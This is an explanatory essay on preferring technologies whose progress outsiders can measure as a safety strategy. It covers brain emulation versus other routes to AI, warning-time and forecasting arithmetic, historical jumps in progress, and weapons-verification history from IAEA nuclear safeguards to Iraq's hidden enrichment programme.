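# Preferring technologies with measurable progress as a safety strategy

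## What does it mean to favour a technology because its progress can be measured?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technologies argue that when more than one line of research could lead to the same powerful capability, society should favour the one whose progress outsiders can measure. They recommend this as a way to lower the risk of catastrophe, because measurement gives the rest of the world some warning and gives regulators a quantity to track.

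Nuclear weapons illustrate the choice. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg calls it luck that a bomb needs rare substances, which a state must refine at great expense in plants that have no other use. Nobody could have ruled out in advance that household ingredients would work as well. Suppose a government could make an equally destructive bomb either by spending years building an enrichment plant, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit, or by using a method that a chemist thought of one afternoon. Its neighbours would have years to negotiate, threaten or prepare while the plant was being built, but no warning of the chemist's idea. Anyone with a say in which route the world took would therefore have a reason to prefer the plant.

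In writing on AI, the most common example is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Its builders would slice and scan a preserved brain, map its connections from the images, and run the result on a supercomputer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that this would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep new theory. Microscopes and supercomputers cost money, take up space and improve at measurable rates. The rival route, in which a programmer finds the right algorithm, might show none of these signs. Writers make similar cases for AI that needs very large amounts of computing power and for AI whose inner workings people can inspect.

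### Changing the order of arrival

The strategy is a special case of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so as to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom coined the term in 2002, prompted by the weakness of bans. He argued in *Existential Risks* that a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably get built whatever the law says. Regulation that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with a tiny robot that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Governments and funders can change how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order, so that defences against such robots arrive before the robots spread, and vaccines and sensors arrive before engineered pathogens.

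Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. When a technology does need them, a state can monitor these inputs and restrict access to them. Measurability is therefore already part of the argument, though Bostrom did not dwell on it.

Even if every important technology will eventually be developed, it still matters when each one arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. This is Bostrom's reply to the objection that reordering is futile. The objection rests on his technological completion conjecture, which he set out in a 2009 paper and repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. The forum summary *Differential technological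 development* collects the relevant passages from the book, including his reply. Bostrom also noticed that scientists bring up futility when somebody proposes to cut their funding and almost never when somebody proposes to raise it. The case for measurable routes depends heavily on his reply, because people who make it accept that the dangerous capability is coming and want only for it to come in circumstances where others can see it.

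The most careful restatement of the general idea comes from the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take climate policy as their model, since governments there have deliberately brought low-emission energy forward. In a summary for a forum audience, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology:

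- Risk-increasing technologies do harm or could cause a catastrophe, as coal power does to the climate.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power station.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave its source alone, as a vaccine does with a pathogen.
- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does.

Under this strategy, a route to powerful AI with measurable progress replaces one whose progress is harder to measure. It should deliver the same capability with less risk, because measurable progress gives people warning.

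Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach works only if someone can anticipate what a technology will do and someone can influence its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, a modest claim that has become more modest over time. The forum summary described a principle of responsible innovation, while the revised abstract describes one lens among others for generating policy options. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also no longer uses the original name.

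Measurability bears on both conditions, anticipation and control. Sandberg observes that a technology is easier to anticipate when it improves in small steps or along a smooth trend. The falling price of DNA sequencing, for example, let people foresee that keeping one's genome private would become nearly impossible. To study control, he reviewed many attempted bans, from margarine to blinding lasers. He concluded that bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail against what he calls "lightweight" technology. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code spreads so easily. These patterns come from a collection of cases rather than a statistical test, and several of the successful bans covered things hardly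 anybody wanted, such as human reproductive cloning, so they don't show that visibility would be enough to restrain a technology that everybody wants.

Another attraction of measurability is that it seems easier to agree on whether outsiders can measure a route's progress than on whether its product will do good. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen criticises the general idea because he finds it hard to say which technologies reduce risk. A missile shield looks defensive, for example, but a country that feels safe behind one may be readier to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) among the technologies worth getting early, because it would help to manage nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it now. Still, the easier question can't simply replace the harder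 one, because measurability is a safety reason to favour a route only if warning leads to better outcomes.

### Warning as a reason in its own right

The researcher Carl Shulman raised the link between visibility and safety in an online discussion of brain emulation. He reported that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two groups that studied such risks, agreed it would probably be better for emulation to arrive before AI built from scratch, though further analysis could easily change that judgement. He thought it much less clear that speeding up emulation was the best use of anyone's effort. One open issue he listed was how much warning each technology would give. He argued that the easier a transition is to see coming, the more likely it is that people with relevant skills and only weak incentives will deal with it. Most officials, executives and scientists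 fit that description, since they won't give up a career for a remote possibility but may well act on a danger that is clearly coming.

Shulman then drew a conclusion that is in tension with the strategy. If visible dangers attract help from ordinary people and institutions, unusually far-sighted people may do more good by working on the dangers that give little warning, since nobody else will. The same fact might lead a government choosing between routes to prefer the visible one, and a small foundation to leave that route to others and spend its money preparing for the invisible one.

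Predictability is also one of several considerations in *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours expects that researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* before they emulate people, which would give society some time to prepare. (Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests the first emulations of simple organisms, fruit flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years.) Emulations might also be easier to interpret than other AI, and might inherit human motives. But the research could hasten dangerous AI of other kinds, and 80,000 Hours is not sure that accelerating emulation would be good overall.

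### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Loose discussions of "transparent" or "predictable" technology often merge four separate properties: whether people can forecast a technology's progress, whether outsiders can observe that progress, whether people can understand the finished system, and whether the finished system is safe. None of these guarantees any of the others.

People can observe research without being able to forecast what it will lead to. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that his superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated the book and used it in the project that produced the stealth bomber. Insiders can also forecast progress that outsiders cannot observe. The managers of a secret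 weapons programme may know to the month when they will have enough uranium, while neighbouring countries know nothing. Both cases lacked legible progress, meaning progress that people outside the project can both measure and interpret.

Favouring a technology because its progress is easy to forecast can conflict with favouring one its builders will understand. Bostrom compares routes to machine intelligence partly by how much they force the builders to understand. He dislikes brute force, such as running genetic algorithms (programs that vary candidate solutions at random and keep the best) on enormous amounts of hardware, because it could succeed without anyone fully understanding what they are building. Yet this may be the easiest route to measure from outside, since an inspector can count the machines. Bostrom prefers a mathematical approach that works from first principles, because its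 builders would more likely have to know what they were doing. But nobody can predict when an insight will come, and an inspector would find little to measure in the work of a few theorists. Emulation also involves this conflict, because its progress is easier to forecast partly because it needs no new theory of the mind, which means its builders could succeed without having one.

A system that people understand can still be unsafe. AIXI is an exact mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would be superintelligent if anybody could supply the physically impossible amount of computing power it needs. Bostrom says that, as best anyone can tell, it would destroy the world. A system could also conceivably be safe without anyone understanding it. For example, a faithful copy of a kind and sensible person might behave well even though nobody could explain how its simulated neurons produced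 its decisions.

The argument for favouring a technology with measurable progress is that people can observe its progress and forecast when it will arrive, which gives them time to prepare. Whether the resulting system is intelligible or safe depends on other facts about the route taken to build it and on how people use that time.

### The argument in five premises

A progress metric is a number meant to show how far a technology has come towards a stated capability. It can be an input metric, which measures what goes into the technology, such as money, computing power or enriched uranium, or a capability metric, such as a test score, which measures what the technology can do. Inputs are often physical and therefore hard to hide, but they measure effort rather than achievement. A test score measures the capability people fear more directly, but it may come late, because a system can't pass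 a test of a dangerous ability until it has that ability.

Warning time is the interval between a recognised signal and the arrival of the dangerous capability. Ufimtsev's book gave Soviet planners no warning time, however long it had been available, because they did not recognise it as a signal.

With these terms in place, the case for favouring a measurable route comes down to five premises:

1. The route has a progress metric.
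2. The metric tracks the distance to the dangerous capability.
3. People outside the project can check it.
4. People act well on the warning.
5. Someone can move development onto this route without advancing a worse one.

A route can have a metric that doesn't reliably track how close it is to its goal. The number of neurons in the largest brain emulated so far would be a metric, but if the last step from mouse to human turned out to be quick, steady progress up to the mouse would have given people false reassurance. Other people also need to be able to check the figures. Legal rules for AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the total number of operations used in training, work only if somebody other than the developer can find out how much was used.

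The premise about acting well faces an old difficulty, which scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. Sandberg notes that the people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most. A good metric would ease this by informing them earlier. It would not address other reasons for inaction, such as profit, rivalry or disagreement over what the number means, and it might make rivalry worse, since competitors can read a progress metric as well as regulators can.

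Getting developers to take the measurable route is harder than preferring it. The measurable route protects nobody if another developer takes the hidden one, and the risk of that grows with the number of developers. If twenty laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of pursuing the hidden route, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The favoured route also has to be good enough for people to want it. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that emulations will ever compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and attributes most of the value of investing in them to scenarios in which the world has already halted AI development.

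If any of the first four premises is false, the strategy mostly wastes effort or creates false confidence, but if the fifth is false, it can do direct harm. Bostrom expected that emulation research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, before producing even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the same concern, arguing that whole emulation requires making partial emulations first, and that these would make dangerous capabilities available to AI researchers. In that case, a funder who backed emulation because it would give a long warning would have helped to speed up a technology that gives much less warning.

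## How much warning can a progress metric give?

In the simplest case, anyone can calculate warning time with a logarithm. Suppose that a metric now stands at C₀, that it multiplies by g every year, and that the dangerous capability arrives when the metric reaches a danger level, C∗. After t years the metric stands at C₀ × gᵗ. Setting this equal to C∗ and solving for t gives the time until arrival:

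t = ln(C∗/C₀) / ln(g)

People can't use all of this time, because the metric keeps growing while they measure it, report it and decide what to do. If those steps take d years in total, the usable warning is ln(C∗/C₀)/ln(g) − d.

A metric that stands at 1 per cent of the danger level and grows fourfold a year will reach that level in ln(100)/ln(4) years, or about 3.3 years. If measuring and reporting take six months and a government then needs eighteen months to agree on a rule and bring it into force, the rule will take effect after two years, when the metric stands at 16 per cent of that level. That leaves about sixteen months before the metric reaches the danger level.

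Because warning time depends on the logarithm of the growth remaining, earlier detection adds less time than one might expect. Noticing the same metric at 0.1 per cent of the danger level instead of 1 per cent adds only 1.7 years. The growth rate matters more. A metric that doubles each year takes 6.6 years to reach the danger level, which leaves 4.6 years after the two-year delay, while one that grows tenfold a year takes two years and leaves no time.

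### Where is the danger level?

The calculation assumes that somebody knows C∗. Physicists can calculate it for a fission bomb, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Nobody has an equivalent figure for most other technologies, and errors can have serious consequences. If the true danger level in the example is a tenth of the assumed one, the capability arrives in 1.7 years, about four months before the government's rule takes effect. If it is ten times higher, the capability is five years away, and the government may have lost credibility by raising a false alarm.

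This problem is severe in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unreliable measurement tools among the main challenges for policymakers who try to forecast AI capabilities. A model that scores 90 per cent on a programming test may still be unable to build working software, so the test doesn't show what score would signal danger. If the metric is computing power, the danger level can also fall over time, because at the upper end of current estimates better methods would let developers reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030.

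A cautious government could act while the metric is still well below its best guess of the danger level. It would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. That trade-off is reasonable if the response is an inspection, but much harder to defend if the response is a halt to development.

### When growth is uneven

Real metrics don't grow by the same factor every year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how much uncertainty this should add to a forecast and tests the answer against historical data. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after an unusually good year progress continues at the average rate from the new level and doesn't return to the old trend line. The same arithmetic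 works for a metric that rises.

Let K be the yearly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the shocks. Over the next t years, t independent shocks accumulate, and their variances add up to K²t. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from the past. An average over m past yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and a forecast for t years ahead repeats the mistake t times, which multiplies its variance by t². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

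variance of the forecast error = K²t + K²t²/m = K²(t + t²/m)

Most of the forecast error comes from future shocks at short horizons, but from misjudging the trend once the horizon is longer than the record. With five years of past changes and a ten-year forecast, the misjudged trend accounts for two-thirds of the error variance.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar panels to polyester and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For the other 53, they used the five latest yearly changes at each possible past date to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about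 twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning here that good years tend to follow good years, and a version of the model that allows for it fits the data well.

Forecast intervals can be wide even for a well-known trend. The cost per watt of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, allowed for autocorrelation, and still estimated a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

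In the earlier example, the metric is at 1 per cent of the danger level and grows fourfold a year, which is a drift of ln(4), or 1.39. The central forecast puts it at the danger level after 3.3 years. If the volatility is 0.5 and the forecast is based on ten past yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error at that point is 0.5 × √(3.3 + 3.3²/10), or about 1.05 on the logarithmic scale. A 90 per cent interval for the metric then runs from 18 per cent of the danger level to more than five times that level.

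The upper edge of that interval reaches the danger level after 2.3 years, and the lower edge after 4.9. A government that wants to be 95 per cent sure of acting while the metric is still below the danger level therefore has 2.3 years, and its two-year delay leaves about four months instead of sixteen. If it also doubles the variance, which seems justified given the historical errors, the upper edge reaches the danger level after 2.0 years, leaving no usable warning.

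Even a volatility of 0.5 may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with volatility rising by about 0.76 for each unit of drift. Transistor costs fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at 0.84 with a volatility of 0.83. No technology in their data improved as fast as the metric in the example, but extending their line that far gives a volatility of about 1.07, which puts the early end of the range at only 1.6 years.

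Later work has given the method some support. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses random walks of this sort to forecast the cost of wind turbines, and the costs in its tests were within the 95 per cent intervals. Forecasting cost from the total number of units produced instead of from time doesn't seem to recover much of the lost precision, though many forecasters prefer this approach, known as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two kinds of forecast nearly always miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

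All of this evidence comes from products that people were already making, and Farmer and Lafond kept only those whose costs were clearly falling. A government facing a new capability can't count on having a cost record like that.

### How often do trends jump?

In a random walk with ordinary shocks, very large jumps almost never happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated how often they happen in history. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the length of bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The work bears on the choice between routes. In *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one of the researchers described the search as a step towards testing the claim that AI, unlike brain emulation, might advance abruptly.

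AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, then pursued the cases for which they could find data. Because this sample is skewed toward abrupt change, the group's frequencies are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

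The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of ten years or more and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

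They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one of these 14 jumps. Some celebrated inventions caused no jump on the measures the group checked. Penicillin, for example, caused none in American deaths from syphilis.

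A less selective sample gives a lower figure. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and identifies big jumps in 12 of them. The post's guess is that a third of those 12 would meet the stricter standard of large and robust, or 8 per cent of all 50 technologies, compared with 32 per cent of the trends in the other study. The post's judgements are quick ones, mostly based on encyclopedia entries.

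*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) estimates that large, robust jumps happen on average about once per trend per thousand years. That rate leaves out smaller jumps that could still eliminate a 3.3-year warning, because the study measures jumps in years of past progress. If a metric grows fourfold a year, a ten-year jump is a millionfold increase, while a leap from 1 per cent of the danger level to the danger level itself is only 3.3 years of progress, too little for the study to record. Grace mentions a chess program in 2008 that was four years ahead of an otherwise very smooth trend. A lead of that size would use up the entire warning in the example.

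Growth also tends to be faster after a jump. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump shortens the warning in two ways. Suppose the metric in the example gains an extra year's growth overnight, taking it to 4 per cent of the danger level, and then grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold. It would reach the danger level in about 1.5 years, well short of the two-year delay.

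Smaller steps are common in at least one industry. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, they tracked the best products on sale and looked for years in which these improved by more than about 26 per cent. These years fell into 63 bursts, 49 of which lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with one of these advances, the opening gain accounted for 79 per cent of the total improvement on average. That share is partly a result of the method, which selects only windows that begin with a big gain.

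M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether data on the wider market helps predict the next advance. Across 204 capabilities, they added twenty indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, to forecasts that used only the past record of the best products. This made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the fuller model's forecast chance of an advance was about 35 per cent, an advance followed only 10 per cent of the time. The result counts against assuming that tracking more indicators gives earlier warning, though these catalogues lacked prices and sales, and more data may still help elsewhere.

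Costs seem to change more smoothly than the specifications of the best product. Grace's figures are consistent with this, with an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. Choosing a broad metric could therefore avoid many surprises, but only if it still captures the danger.

### Dangers from outside the trend

The formula also requires progress to stay within the approach that the metric describes. Explosives met this condition for about a thousand years, until the first nuclear weapons. The usual metric is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that relative effectiveness rose only from around 0.5 to 2 over that millennium, then jumped to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945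 and reached 5 million by 1960.

An analyst who applied the warning formula to the old trend in 1940, with 4,500 as the danger level, would have concluded that this level was more than five thousand years away. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump to nuclear weapons equaled around seven thousand years of past progress, or over three thousand under other assumptions about the earlier trend. Better data on chemical explosives would not have helped, because the new weapon released energy from atomic nuclei and did not depend on improvements in chemistry.

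People who followed physics had some warning of nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to believe that such weapons were plausible from about 1939, roughly six years before the first one. The United States then spent the equivalent of about 1 per cent of a year's national income building them. The warning came from a discovery whose importance only specialists could judge, and it did not appear on a chart of explosive power.

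The jump nearly disappears when measured by cost per unit of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that making one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. The evidence is weak, and the figure excludes the cost of the Manhattan Project, but it gives no sign that explosive power suddenly became cheap. The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that manufacturing costs were comparable during the war, though it estimates that by 1950 atomic bombing was an order of magnitude cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

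AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests looking for measures that don't change abruptly, because they are easier to forecast. But a measure can be smooth because it leaves out what changed. In 1945, a general who tracked only the price of explosive power would have seen nothing remarkable, even though a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

Sometimes outsiders can see the other approach coming. Before 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by aircraft, and the quickest in the AI Impacts series averaged 288 knots. The first intercontinental ballistic missile travelled at about 10,000 knots. It could hardly have been much slower, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight needs roughly 7,000 knots to get across. Grace argues that anyone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.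 Technologies that need several inputs at once can also jump when the last input arrives. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they didn't improve the transatlantic record until 1919, when one could fly far enough to cross without stopping. It crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

It is easy to overrate such warnings in hindsight. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) separates how progress happened from what people could have predicted at the time. The rocket trend looks decisive now because everyone knows that rockets won. One commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* objected that a smooth curve is of little use if only a tiny group of researchers saw it and even they did not know where it would lead. The replies defend the search for jumps as a way to estimate how common they are. That is fair, but a smooth curve gave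 no warning time if nobody recognised it as a signal.

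## What happened when governments monitored weapons by what they could count?

Outsiders can rely on a progress metric only if they can check it. Governments have often tried to check each other's weapons, succeeding with some and failing with others. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe propose an explanation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so a country that promises not to build a weapon can usually keep building something similar, and its rivals have to work out which of the two it is building.

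The theory depends on two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the objects look like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed separately, how armed forces deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its big guns and heavy armour, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and economy. Aircraft have hundreds of uses, while nuclear technology is important but has only a few.

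When distinguishability is low, states need more information to catch cheating, and they often have to get it from inspectors on site. High integration makes those inspectors more of a threat. Someone who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones will also learn how the country makes its other drones, and which buildings to bomb in a war. Putting the two properties together gives four predictions:

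| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreement possible if states check from a distance or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | Agreement very unlikely (cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons since the industrial revolution. Some of the technologies changed over time, so they counted 29 episodes. Both episodes with the best prospects for agreement produced one. Of the five with the worst prospects, only biotechnology did, and that treaty has no verification system. In six episodes, the technology had few uses but its military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart, and three of the six produced agreements.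 States often reached agreements in the remaining sixteen, and in eight of those they relied entirely on their own intelligence services.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets flew from large, well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached a deal. With anti-satellite weapons, the distinction became harder to draw, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on these weapons in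 1978, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds.

But politics also changed over the same years. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a historian's study of the American archives, gives a simpler reason for the failure in 1964: the Soviets were behind, and a freeze would have kept them there. By 1972 they had caught up in launchers. Both explanations fit, and comparing 1964 with 1972 can't distinguish between them.

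Vaynman and Volpe also scored every technology themselves, as high or low, after the outcomes were known. They covered all the weapons they could identify, which makes it less likely that they picked convenient examples, but groups of two or five episodes are too small to show much. They left out technologies that can't be weapons on their own, including high-performance computers, which they would have scored as hard to tell apart and widely used.

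### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear material is the most favourable large case, even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But an inspector who sees everything in such a plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviets would use them to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military risk. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

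Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, check their nuclear material. The method resembles an audit. Each country declares its material, and the operators of each plant record what comes in and what goes out. Inspectors periodically take stock and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and other removals − closing stock

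They also count fuel assemblies, take samples for analysis, and put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms.

The result is never exactly zero, so the agency needs to know how much missing material matters. It uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below that level, including natural uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

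Inspectors also have to find a loss in time. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb:

- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days.
- Pure compounds of these materials, such as oxides, would take 1 to 3 weeks.
- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside used reactor fuel would take 1 to 3 months.
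- Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months.

These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, so the time inspectors have to detect a loss should roughly match the conversion time, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. If inspectors visited a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and a country removed 8 kg the day after a visit, it could finish the metal parts about three weeks before anyone noticed. With low-enriched uranium, the same schedule would leave at least two months of warning.

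This is about as good as a progress metric can be, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without such material and physics sets a rough minimum amount. But the amount treated as dangerous is partly a policy choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the figure as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded.

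Measurement error also makes large plants hard to monitor. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error in its annual balance is half a per cent, the error is 25 kg, or about three significant quantities. An operator could remove a little at a time and keep the total loss within that error. Cruder methods include replacing real fuel with dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are visiting.

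### The plant that nobody had declared

Iraq avoided most of these difficulties by enriching uranium that it never declared. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. United Nations inspectors discovered the scale of its weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay (1992), estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and might have cost between $5 billion and $10 billion.

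The core of the programme was electromagnetic separation, in which a machine sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. American scientists had used this method during the Second World War, and Iraq started from their unclassified data. Foreign experts had mostly expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error.

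The plant was large and visible, but Western analysts did not recognise what it was for. Its main building, at Tarmiya, measured about 80 by 120 metres and drew power from 132 one-megawatt transformers. Iraq had buried the power line and put up no obvious military defences, and during the war the analysts thought the site might be for centrifuges or missiles. They realised it was important only after an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment. A defector later explained what the programme was.

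Measuring Iraq's output would not have helped much either. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 per cent at Tuwaitha and 685 grams enriched to 3 per cent at Tarmiya. Together these contain about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 per cent of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Yet Davis and Kay thought Iraq was only 18 to 30 months from having enough for a bomb. Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, which at their design performance would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Only eight were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 working.

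The IAEA had been checking declared material, as its agreement with Iraq required. It had the authority to request special inspections of other sites, but had never used it anywhere. Close monitoring of one enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, had also helped push Iraq toward a method that nobody was monitoring. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because they expected their purchases to attract attention.

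Enrichment was also becoming easier to hide. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which lets through slightly more of the lighter isotope. The plants were hard to conceal because they were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. A centrifuge spins the gas at high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. It separates far more at each step than a barrier does and needs only a small fraction of the power, so a plant that could supply a weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary industrial building, even though a bomb takes as much uranium as before.

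After Iraq, the IAEA began to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. From 1997 it offered them an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and this protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

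### Why biological weapons are harder to count

Inspectors have no useful equivalent of the significant quantity for biological weapons. Microbes multiply, so a country can destroy its entire stock and grow a new one from a small sample. Inspectors can learn little from the equipment either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Even the research is ambiguous, since scientists have to study how a pathogen causes harm to develop a defence against it. Stockpiles and special delivery vehicles exposed a few large programmes, but most were small and could be hidden among defensive projects.

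States first dealt with this by banning the use of weapons in war, which they could see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using biological and chemical weapons in war but left countries free to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and possessing biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme.

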